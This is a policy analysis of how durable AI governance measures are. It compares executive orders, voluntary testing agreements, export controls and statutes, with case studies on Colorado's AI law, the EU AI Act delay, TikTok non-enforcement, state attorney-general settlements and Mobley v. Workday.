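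Tillipman's main evidence that such arrangements last is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks the security of cloud services. It began in 2011 as guidance from the White House budget office, and soon companies could hardly sell cloud services to the government without FedRAMP approval. The program lasted through two changes of party in the White House before Congress wrote it into law in 2022. She also cites the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, which grew out of a 2010 executive order on sensitive information and now appears in defense contracts. Industry lobbying narrowed that program and delayed it for years but did not stop it.

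### Would a secret standard last as well?

FedRAMP supports the claim that a voluntary program can become a requirement through government purchasing, but it is weaker evidence that the program for frontier models will. Tillipman chose programs that succeeded, so those examples don't show how many others agencies abandoned. As a counterexample, President Johnson's 1965 order on discrimination by federal contractors shaped what contractors did for almost 60 years, but Trump was able to revoke it in a day because Congress had never written those particular duties into law.

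The comparison with FedRAMP is also weaker because the NSA's benchmark is classified. A cloud company can read FedRAMP's security requirements, build a product that meets them and prove this to buyers. It then wants the requirements to continue, because it has paid to comply and its rivals must pay too. A model developer cannot design for a threshold it does not know. It can invest in secure facilities and staff with security clearances, but that only gives it a reason to want the review process to continue, whatever level of safety the process requires.

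The two programs also certify different things. FedRAMP approval means a service has met a security standard, while a "covered" designation means a model is dangerous enough to need special handling. A buyer could reasonably require proof that a developer took part in the review, but taking part does not show that the model is safe to use.

The comparison with FedRAMP can still be useful even if some of the testing is secret. Defense contractors have long built equipment to classified specifications, and a government that published its hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them. Tillipman accepts the need for some secrecy. She wants CAISI to publish the general method and standards and the NSA to supply classified details in a separate annex, with accredited outside firms doing much of the testing. That system would resemble FedRAMP much more closely, and more companies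 would have reason to defend it.

As it stands, government purchasing could well keep developers submitting models for review. It is much less likely to keep that review demanding, because officials can loosen a classified threshold without any contractor or competitor noticing.

### Is it licensing, and should it be?

Supporters of the June order see it as a measured response to a real danger. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised it for treating AI as a security issue without making every developer seek permission. He also warned, in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), that a review based on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later" and let future administrations pressure developers over lawful content. Commerce imposed the export controls ten days after he spoke, though it used a different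 power.

Critics on the right and left have called the result licensing without law. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to win approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to one president deciding in secret. It argues that under unpublished rules, he could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

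"Licensing" literally describes Anthropic's case in June, when Commerce required a license before any foreigner could use the models. It fits GPT-5.6 more loosely, since OpenAI agreed to a request and no known order prevented it from going ahead. Whether the August framework amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a developer that refuses to take part. If one released a covered model without review and faced no consequences, the critics would have to reconsider the term.

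Some of the same people want Congress to create a formal power to restrict models. Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to allow and block models, it needs a statute with meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. An OpenAI executive told Politico that his company would also push for mandatory evaluations. Such a law could entrench the largest developers, which can most easily afford to comply, but the present system also favors them because they are the companies that deal directly with the government. Several bills are pending.

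The critics have the better argument about procedure. The hacking risk explains why the government wanted to act fast, and it may justify keeping some tests secret, but it is not a reason to withhold an unclassified framework or the law it rests on.

### The power is more durable than the safeguards

The events of 2026 show that the power to intervene is durable but the protections are much less so. The table lists the two separately, and its last column shows what a later administration would inherit.

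| Measure | Legal basis | How it can end | What a later administration could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | Memoranda with each company | Either side withdraws, or both rewrite the terms | Sign new agreements with willing companies |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | The president's authority over agencies | A new order; a developer can also decline to take part | Order a similar review |
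| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Export Control Reform Act, on a disputed reading | Commerce lifted them after 18 days | Send another letter at once |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None; OpenAI agreed to a request | The administration approved a wider launch after 12 days | Ask again |
| Participation as a condition of federal contracts | Agencies' purchasing powers | An agency changes its terms, or new purchasing rules forbid the condition | Put the condition into new contracts |

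The power to restrict models through export law has become more useful now that officials have used it once. Developers know that officials can restrict a model by letter at short notice, and a later president could cite the episode as a precedent. However, a judge could still rule that remote use of a model is not an export. Congress could remove that weakness by passing the House's bill on remote access, though the bill would not require anyone to test a model.

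CAISI's testing depends on agreements that either side can leave, yet it has lasted the longest of these measures. This suggests that voluntary safeguards can last when they suit both the companies and the government. But it is little evidence of what would happen if testers found a serious danger in a valuable product and the developer wanted to release it anyway. A developer can decline to share its next model, and an administration that wants a faster release can choose not to insist.

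A future president who thought the danger exaggerated could end reviews under Executive Order 14409 without revoking it. A new NSA director could set the classified threshold so high that no model qualified. People outside the government might never learn of the change, whereas the FTC had to publish an order and give its reasons when it released Rytr from its settlement.

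## Are statutes more durable?

A statute is much harder to repeal than guidance is to withdraw, and Congress seldom repeals one that has lasted ten years. But a legislature can postpone or replace a statute before companies have to obey it, and an administration can leave one unenforced. Recently, Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect, the European Union postponed much of its own AI Act, and the United States left a law on TikTok's ownership unenforced for a year.

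### What a repeal takes

To repeal a federal statute, Congress must pass a bill in both houses and either get the president's signature or override a veto. The Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate and hold a vote.

A party that has lost an election has far more power to protect a statute than an agency action. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in one notice, and two FTC commissioners cancelled the Rytr order by themselves. The losing party could not stop either. In January 2025, Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress, but with only 53 Senate seats, they would have needed seven votes from outside their party to repeal most laws.

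The 60-vote threshold is less secure than the rest of the process, because it is a Senate rule that a majority can change. It also does not apply to budget reconciliation, a procedure for passing tax and spending bills by simple majority. Congress probably could not use reconciliation to repeal a duty to test frontier models, because the procedure excludes provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, but it could use it to cut the funding for checking those tests.

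### How long laws and orders have lasted

Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, argues that Congress finds it harder to repeal laws than to pass new ones, partly because repeals leave less room for bargaining. Lawmakers can adjust a new bill until enough of them support it, but a repeal is close to a yes-or-no choice. By the time a repeal is proposed, the people who benefit from the law have organized to defend it, and the party that passed it does not want to give its rivals a victory.

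He and Nathaniel Birkhead tested this on every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years, which they sorted into new laws, amendments, reauthorizations, spending bills and repeals. Repeals were the least likely to pass either house, even after the researchers controlled for other features of the bills.

Ragusa and Birkhead compiled a list of major repeals from 1877 to 2012, using old newspapers and reference books because the government keeps no such list. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), they applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. Laws were most likely to be repealed when the majority party was united and had just returned from a long time in the minority. Republicans were in that position in 1995, and the model predicts that a one-standard-deviation increase in unity raised the chance of repeal by 208%, roughly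 tripling it. When a party had controlled both houses for the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

Ragusa places most of the risk of repeal in a law's first ten years. An AI statute passed in 2027 would therefore be most at risk until 2037, a period with three presidential elections. Good drafting may not help much, since he found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they are defective.

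Ragusa cautioned that Congress can also undo a law by amending it or cutting its funding, which a count of repeals can miss. He thought that two of President Biden's main economic laws, the CHIPS Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, had a good chance of surviving the Congress that began in 2025. Congress has repealed neither outright. But in July 2025, Republicans used budget reconciliation to end or phase out many of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits, with the vice president breaking a tie in the Senate. The same bill made the tax credit for chip factories more generous.

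Amendments follow a different pattern from repeals. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that Congress was more likely to amend significant laws it had passed under divided government or when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 while President Trump remains in office, so on this finding, any AI statute passed in the following two years will be more likely to be amended. But an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, and a law about frontier models will probably need some amendments.

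Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) used survival analysis on revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013, and found that an order's lifespan depended on its own features and on the political climate it later faced. A later study, *Between Two Fires*, found that presidents eventually altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders counted more than once. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year. Presidents altered fewer orders when they themselves were unpopular, or when Congress was united or controlled by the other party.

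More than two-thirds of those orders were therefore never revoked during the study, so executive orders are more durable than the 15 months that Executive Order 14110 lasted might suggest. Many revocations also only removed orders that were no longer in use. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 at once, and his White House described them all as obsolete or inactive. But presidents are most inclined to revoke the orders they disagree with most, and AI orders have been in that group since 2025.

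This research supports the general belief that statutes last longer, but it doesn't measure the difference, because none of the studies compares laws and orders on the same scale. None covers a law regulating AI companies either. Congress also tends to pass laws that already have broad support, so moving an unpopular AI policy from an order into a statute would not necessarily make it last as long as a typical statute. FedRAMP, for example, had lasted 11 years as executive policy before Congress wrote it into law. The studies also track changes to the text of a law or order, not whether anyone enforced it.

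### Colorado replaced its law before it took effect

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies that built or used these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and most companies that used them would also have had to run risk-management programs and assess the systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but publicly expressed reservations. The requirements were to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 lawmakers postponed them to June 30, 2026.

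xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged Colorado's AI law in federal court, and a judge temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Senators introduced a replacement four days later. It passed the Senate 34-1 and the House 57-6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and Governor Polis signed it on May 14.

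The new law keeps several rights for individuals. A company that uses an automated tool to make an important decision about someone must disclose this. If the decision goes against the person, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. Developers must give their customers documentation on a tool's intended uses and known limits. But the new law drops the risk-management programs and the broad duty to prevent discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) calls the change a substantial narrowing. The attorney general enforces the new law, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

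These duties begin on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). By then, more than two and a half years will have passed since Colorado enacted its first AI law, and no company will have had to carry out that law's main duties.

Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office throughout, so the replacement did not follow a change of leadership. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both laws. A hearing record from the Colorado General Assembly (2026) shows that the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union testified in support of the replacement.

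Colorado's repeal bill passed 34-1 and 57-6, margins that would clear any threshold Congress uses. The state's Senate has no equivalent of the federal 60-vote threshold, which could make its laws easier to repeal than federal ones. But such a rule would not have protected the original law, because it had lost nearly all its defenders in the legislature.

### Europe moved the deadline

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Most of the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were to follow a year later.

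Companies were supposed to have technical standards to work from. A company that follows one of the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, which is far easier than working out compliance alone. In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which has since been updated. The main duties would have started two months earlier.

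In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved them in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as recorded in Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). National governments gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline they were meant to move. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blamed the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

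High-risk systems covered by the first deadline now have until December 2, 2027, and AI in regulated products has until August 2, 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers also softened a duty to train staff about AI and narrowed the definition of a safety component, which takes some systems out of the high-risk category. They banned AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without consent and gave the Commission's AI Office more power.

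The delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI. Those rules had applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule in August 2026.

The high-risk duties are also largely intact. White & Case told clients that the extra time does not materially reduce the work. Raposo (2026), who thinks the act regulates too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real." Such disappointment from an opponent of heavy regulation suggests that the act has held up fairly well. But with one standard finished and about a year left, lawmakers could easily face pressure for another delay. Companies that spent money preparing for August 2026 have also learned that waiting might have been cheaper.

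### TikTok and the unenforced ban

The TikTok law had nearly every advantage a statute can have. The House passed it 360-58 and the Senate 79-18, as part of a package that included foreign aid, and President Biden signed it in April 2024. It barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or supporting TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold it by January 19, 2025. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

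On January 20, 2025, President Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days. He extended the pause four times, the last time into January 2026. The law allowed the president to postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only after certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place. Trump gave TikTok far more time than that without using this procedure.

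The law still affected what companies did. It set a penalty of up to $5,000 per user, and TikTok claimed 170 million American users, so Apple or Google could in theory have owed $850 billion. Both kept TikTok out of their app stores for more than three weeks after Trump's order. They restored it on February 13, after the Justice Department assured them in writing that it would not penalize them. In other letters, made public that July, Attorney General Pam Bondi told companies that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" its claims against them. No court has tested whether the letters would stop a later attorney general from suing.

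ByteDance eventually gave up control. In September 2025, Trump declared that a planned joint venture with American and other investors met the law's definition of a sale, a decision the law left to the president. The deal closed in January 2026 and left ByteDance with just under 20%. Critics questioned the new company's independence because it would license TikTok's recommendation algorithm from ByteDance, and Congress had tried to rule out continued cooperation on the algorithm. Still, ByteDance would probably not have sold anything without the law. The law was in force all year, and companies partly acted on it even though nobody enforced it.

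### Why courts seldom order enforcement

*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) is the leading case on enforcement discretion, an agency's freedom to decide which violations to pursue. Death row prisoners asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, because the agency had never approved the drugs for that purpose. The FDA refused, the prisoners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for the agency.

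Justice William Rehnquist thought agencies were better placed than judges to weigh whether they would win a case, whether it fits their priorities and whether they have the staff for it. He added that an agency that declines to act is not using its power against anyone's liberty or property, and he compared it to a prosecutor who decides not to bring charges. Courts therefore presume that they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

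Congress can overcome that presumption by telling an agency when it must act. The Court also left open whether judges could intervene if an agency's general policy was so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. Trump's order on TikTok was a good candidate for that exception because officials had promised in advance not to enforce the law's central ban against anyone, rather than deciding that a particular case wasn't worth their time.

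The lawsuit would still have needed a plaintiff with a concrete injury. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants, even though they said its policy cost them money. A rival video app that was losing users to TikTok might have had a better claim, but none is known to have sued.

A law on frontier models could go unenforced in the same way. Suppose Congress required developers to test new models for dangerous abilities and let only the Commerce Department impose penalties. A new secretary could announce that the department would not penalize anyone. Developers would still be legally required to test their models, but critics would struggle to find someone who could sue, because few people can show that an untested model has injured them before something goes wrong.

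Developers who skipped the tests would still take some risk. The government usually has five years to seek civil penalties, longer than a presidential term, so a company that broke the law in 2029 could face a case in 2033. The TikTok law suggests that the threat of a later case works when the penalty is enormous. A large developer would worry much less about a modest fine that might come four years later.

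### Are these cases exceptional?

The TikTok, Colorado and European laws faced unusual obstacles. Tens of millions of voters used TikTok, and Trump believed it had helped him win younger ones. Colorado was trying something no other state had done, and Europe's timetable depended on standards that did not exist. Most statutes have less trouble. The FDA has kept reviewing AI medical devices under presidents of both parties, and lenders still have to explain why they refuse credit. California's law on frontier models took effect on time in January 2026, and New York has passed one too.

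Administrations of both parties have declined to enforce major statutes. In 2013 the Obama administration postponed the Affordable Care Act's requirement that larger employers offer health insurance, although the act set its start date. The EEOC's retreat from disparate-impact claims is another example.

The Corporate Transparency Act is a closer parallel to an AI reporting duty. It required millions of companies, most of them small, to tell the Treasury who owned them. Congress enacted it in January 2021 as part of a defense bill, overriding President Trump's veto. In March 2025, the Treasury announced that it would not penalize American companies for failing to report, and later that month it exempted them by an interim rule. The act gave the Treasury some power to grant exemptions, and officials used it to release nearly all the companies Congress had meant to cover.

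Age seems to explain much of the difference. The duties that lapsed or moved were nearly all new, and few companies had built them into their routines. Lenders have been sending refusal letters for decades, they have whole departments to do it, and their customers expect a reason. An AI statute would have none of that support at first, so it would be most at risk in its early years, as statutes are in Ragusa's research on repeals.

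### What the wording can prevent

A statute can fail through repeal, delay or non-enforcement, and its authors have very different amounts of control over each.

| Failure | What happens to the duty | Main example | What the statute's text can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The legislature removes or replaces it | Colorado in 2026 | Very little, because one legislature cannot bind the next |
| Delay | It survives, but starts later | The EU in 2026; Colorado in 2025 | Start early and avoid depending on unfinished work |
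| Non-enforcement | It stays in force, but nobody pursues violations | TikTok in 2025 | Order specific action, limit exemptions and let others enforce |

Drafters can do the most to prevent delay when it would come from an agency or a missing document. European lawmakers could have said what companies should do if the standards were late, for instance by letting them follow simpler requirements in the meantime. A legislature can always vote for a delay, but it has less reason to if companies can already comply. Starting early also helps protect a law from repeal, since a law that is already working has more people to defend it. Colorado's original law was due to take effect 21 months after it was signed, which gave opponents two regular sessions and a special session to change it.

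Ordering an official to act is not enough to prevent non-enforcement. The TikTok law provided that the attorney general "shall" investigate possible violations and "shall" pursue the ones she found, but that wording had no effect in 2025.

Similar wording did allow judicial review in *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975). A 1959 statute told the secretary of labor to investigate complaints about union elections and to sue within 60 days if he found probable cause that someone had broken the rules. A defeated candidate complained, the secretary declined to sue, and the Supreme Court held that the candidate could have a judge review the secretary's reasons. In *Heckler*, Rehnquist wrote that *Dunlop* was different because Congress had clearly taken away the secretary's discretion.

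The 1959 law also let a particular person with an obvious stake in the result file a complaint that the secretary had to answer by a deadline. The TikTok law had no complaint procedure, and only the attorney general could enforce it.

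## What do state enforcement and private lawsuits add?

The president cannot dismiss state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. If a law lets states or injured people sue, companies still face possible lawsuits after the agency responsible for the law stops enforcing it. Companies have little to fear from an inactive agency if no one else can enforce the law, as with the TikTok ban. State and private enforcement works best for AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, because the people it harms can go to court. It works less well for frontier models, because only a few state officials can enforce the new safety laws.

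### Why more enforcers help

Suppose three enforcers each have a 50% chance of dropping a type of case after an election. If they decide independently, the chance that all three drop it is one in eight. The real chance is probably higher, because enforcers influence one another. State attorneys general from the president's party may follow his lead, and private lawyers often rely on evidence an agency has gathered. Still, a rejected applicant who wants compensation has a reason to sue no matter who won the election.

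States can pass AI statutes, as Colorado did. Their attorneys general can also apply existing consumer law to AI, since every state bans deceptive business practices. Congress has let states enforce some federal law too, including the ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance, which the CFPB also enforces. A private right of action lets injured people sue without waiting for an official to act.

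New York has picked up cases that the CFPB dropped. In February 2025 the agency dropped a lawsuit accusing Capital One of cheating savings customers out of more than $2 billion in interest. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the bank over the same accounts in May. In August she sued the company behind the payment network Zelle, five months after the CFPB dropped its case. Neither lawsuit was about AI, but an attorney general could take over an AI case in the same way.

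### Settlements in Texas and Massachusetts

In September 2024, Texas reached one of the first state settlements over generative AI, with Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Attorney General Ken Paxton, a Republican, alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and misled hospitals.

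Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid none, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). For five years, the company must clearly disclose the measurements behind its advertising. The state asked a district court to approve the agreement (Holland & Knight, 2024). Pieces complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the deal, which did not mention the safety of its products. Alder, who edits The HIPAA Journal, quotes the company as adding that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations. Like most of the FTC's AI cases, this one concerned the company's claims, and Texas set no accuracy standard for the software.

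Massachusetts went further in July 2025, when the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million and change how it uses AI (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell, a Democrat, alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model had scored applicants partly on the average loan default rate at their college, which penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denied breaking the law.

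Campbell also objected to Earnest's refusal letters. Employees chose reasons from a drop-down menu that left out some of the factors Earnest's models used, so they sometimes gave applicants an inaccurate reason. The CFPB had warned lenders about almost exactly this practice in its 2023 guidance, and Massachusetts announced its settlement two months after the agency withdrew that guidance.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* requires Earnest to test its underwriting models every year, keep an inventory of their training data and test results, and give specific and accurate reasons in refusal letters. Earnest must stop using colleges' default rates and may not automatically reject every noncitizen without a green card. Its reports to the attorney general end after about four years, but the agreement gives no end date for the testing.

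Although the agreement was filed in court, the parties can amend it by signing a new document, without a judge's approval. A later attorney general could therefore release Earnest much as the FTC released Rytr. However, Campbell gave up only her own office's claims, so borrowers and other agencies can still sue over the same conduct.

Campbell's case also depended partly on federal law, because she treated violations of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as violations of the state's consumer law. The CFPB has since decided that the federal act does not cover disparate impact. Campbell had separately alleged that using the default rates was unfair under state law, and a future case would be safer relying on that claim. It would also need to move faster, since Earnest had stopped using the default rates in this model in 2017, almost eight years before the settlement.

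### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is a leading private lawsuit over AI in hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and that they all rejected him, sometimes within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

Mobley relied on Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act and Section 1981, an older law against race discrimination in contracts. All four let individuals sue. Other applicants have joined him, and the plaintiffs have added claims under California law. They argue that Workday's AI may reproduce past bias because the company trains it on information about employers' existing staff, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.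 Workday denies this and says its tools look only at qualifications.

The main legal question was whether these laws cover a software vendor that employs none of the applicants. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that they could, because an employer's "agent" is also liable and Workday's customers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to its software. She gave the example, described by Seyfarth, of a vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, which employers then use without knowing this. If agents were not liable, no one would be liable for that intentional discrimination. Under her ruling, though, a company that merely sold a spreadsheet program would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40.

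The table lists the main rulings. Its sources are Chang, *Algorithm as Agent* (a Stanford Law Review essay), HR Dive (2026) and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

| Date | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | It dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue |
| May 2025 | It allowed a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, on a preliminary basis |
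| July 2025 | It extended that group to cover AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought |
| March 2026 | It held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law |
| June 1, 2026 | It let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protected them |
| June 22, 2026 | It let the claims under California law continue |
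| July 2026 | It refused to let Workday appeal the March ruling immediately |

If its reasoning survives an appeal, the June 22 ruling could let rejected applicants in states with weak laws rely on California's. Workday argued that California law did not protect people outside the state who were applying for jobs elsewhere. Judge Lin disagreed because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). She also let the plaintiffs argue that Workday's software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability.

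No court has found that Workday discriminated. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify classes alleging discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The company says most of them have no evidence that its AI ever scored them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

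Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a reason to doubt that AI caused every rejection, but the comparison cannot show whether the software raised the rejection rate for older applicants, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly report being rejected. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

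### What the EEOC's retreat changed

Mobley's lawsuit against Workday continued even after the EEOC, which had supported it, turned against disparate-impact claims. According to Seyfarth, the agency had never itself sued an employer over AI. Its main contribution was an April 2024 brief arguing that a vendor could be directly liable. Judge Lin accepted that Workday could be an employer's agent but rejected the EEOC's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency.

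Chang argues that the agent theory never depended on the EEOC's AI guidance, so withdrawing the guidance did not weaken it. Title VII itself makes an employer's agent liable. Congress did not define "agent," and courts give such undefined words the meaning they already had in judge-made law. Chang favors holding vendors liable, but Lin's orders support the narrower point that Lin relied on the statute.

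The theory is still open to the objection that an agent normally works under someone else's control, and an employer cannot inspect the inner workings of Workday's models. Chang replies that employers keep legal control because they can turn features off, override a result or cancel the contract. An appeals court may accept this, but the employer's control is less obvious for AI than for a human recruiter who takes instructions.

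Workday also argued that the end of *Chevron* deference undermined a 2017 decision letting applicants bring disparate-impact age claims, because that decision had relied on deference to the EEOC. Lin found that it had not. She added that the EEOC's longstanding view was persuasive anyway, so a formal reversal by the agency would weaken the support for her ruling without removing its main basis. The ruling is at greater risk from higher courts, since two federal appeals courts have held that this part of the age discrimination law does not protect applicants, and the Ninth Circuit could eventually agree.

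People without lawyers lost more than Mobley did. When the EEOC closed their disparate-impact charges, it told staff to send these workers "right to sue" letters, which give them 90 days to sue in federal court, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). The workers kept their legal claim, as Venable's *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025) confirms, but lost a free investigation by an agency that can demand an employer's records. One worker sued the EEOC in October 2025 for closing her charge. The agency has also begun withdrawing from disparate-impact lawsuits it had filed, and Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive to Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* reports that plaintiffs are continuing without it.

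Private lawyers cannot fully replace the agency. In disparate-impact cases, Title VII allows back pay and court orders, but not punitive damages or damages for emotional harm. One rejected applicant can rarely recover enough to pay for an expert on algorithms, so it matters a great deal whether a court certifies a class. Companies can also try to use arbitration clauses to keep customers out of court. Bot Mutiny reported that xAI recently failed to enforce one in a dispute over subscription renewals, but only because its sign-up page did not make the terms conspicuous enough.

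Some plaintiffs sue under consumer reporting laws instead of Title VII, so they do not have to prove discrimination. In January 2026, lawyers including former EEOC chair Jenny Yang sued Eightfold AI, which ranks job candidates for employers, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on how the federal act applies to algorithmic hiring scores, but private plaintiffs can still ask a court to apply the act.

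### Who enforces the frontier-model laws?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give private plaintiffs a much smaller role. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, which reach $1 million per violation, but employees who face retaliation for reporting dangers can sue.

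New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and its duties begin in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Most leading American developers will have to obey both laws, so enforcement would not end if one attorney general neglected it. But two officials offer weak protection compared with the thousands of people who can sue over a hiring tool. California's law on companion chatbots, by contrast, lets injured users sue. A complaint against Google over a 13-year-old's use of Gemini relies partly on that law, according to Bot Mutiny.

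Legislators had a reason not to let the public sue under the frontier laws. A missing safety report rarely injures an identifiable person, and lawyers might bring weak cases to extract settlements. A narrower right to sue would avoid much of that problem, for instance by letting a court order a developer to publish a missing report but not award money.

### Washington's pressure on the states

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. The order cannot cancel them, because preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorized. Trump could only tell federal agencies to use the powers they already had.

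President Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state laws in court. A lawsuit can permanently end a state law only if a judge finds that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In April 2026 the department joined xAI's case against Colorado's original AI Act, arguing that the act violated the right to equal protection. Colorado replaced the act the next month, before a court made a final ruling on that argument. The government would also struggle to argue that a state law is invalid merely because it affects companies elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of that theory in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs.

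Trump also told the Commerce Department to withhold some leftover broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allows. A state that loses money keeps its law, but its legislators may decide the law is not worth the cost. The state could argue in court that Congress provided the money for internet access and never made it depend on AI policy. The Supreme Court requires Congress to state conditions on federal money clearly.

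In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on state laws that affect what AI systems produce. The FTC argues that a company may deceive consumers if it alters its AI's outputs to satisfy a state law. If a state required a lender to adjust a model that rejected too many Black applicants, for example, the FTC could argue that customers expected the model's unaltered prediction and received an altered one.

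That argument has several problems. Deception under Section 5 depends on what a company leads people to believe, so a lender could usually avoid it by disclosing the adjustment. The lender could then comply with both state law and Section 5, which makes a conflict between them hard to show. Section 5 also has no clause expressly overriding state law. Even a final policy statement would only be guidance, so a judge would not have to accept the FTC's reading. The statement could still matter to a company that fears an FTC investigation more than a state lawsuit.

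Only Congress can settle the matter, and it has repeatedly declined to. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then failed to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill, shortly before Trump signed his order. Congress has also not passed the federal law that the order called for, which would override many state AI laws but spare some subjects, such as child safety.

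A future preemption law might not affect every enforcer equally. The House's moratorium exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology. Under similar wording, Massachusetts could probably still bring a case like the one against Earnest, and Mobley's federal claims would continue. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be much more likely to be preempted because they single out AI.

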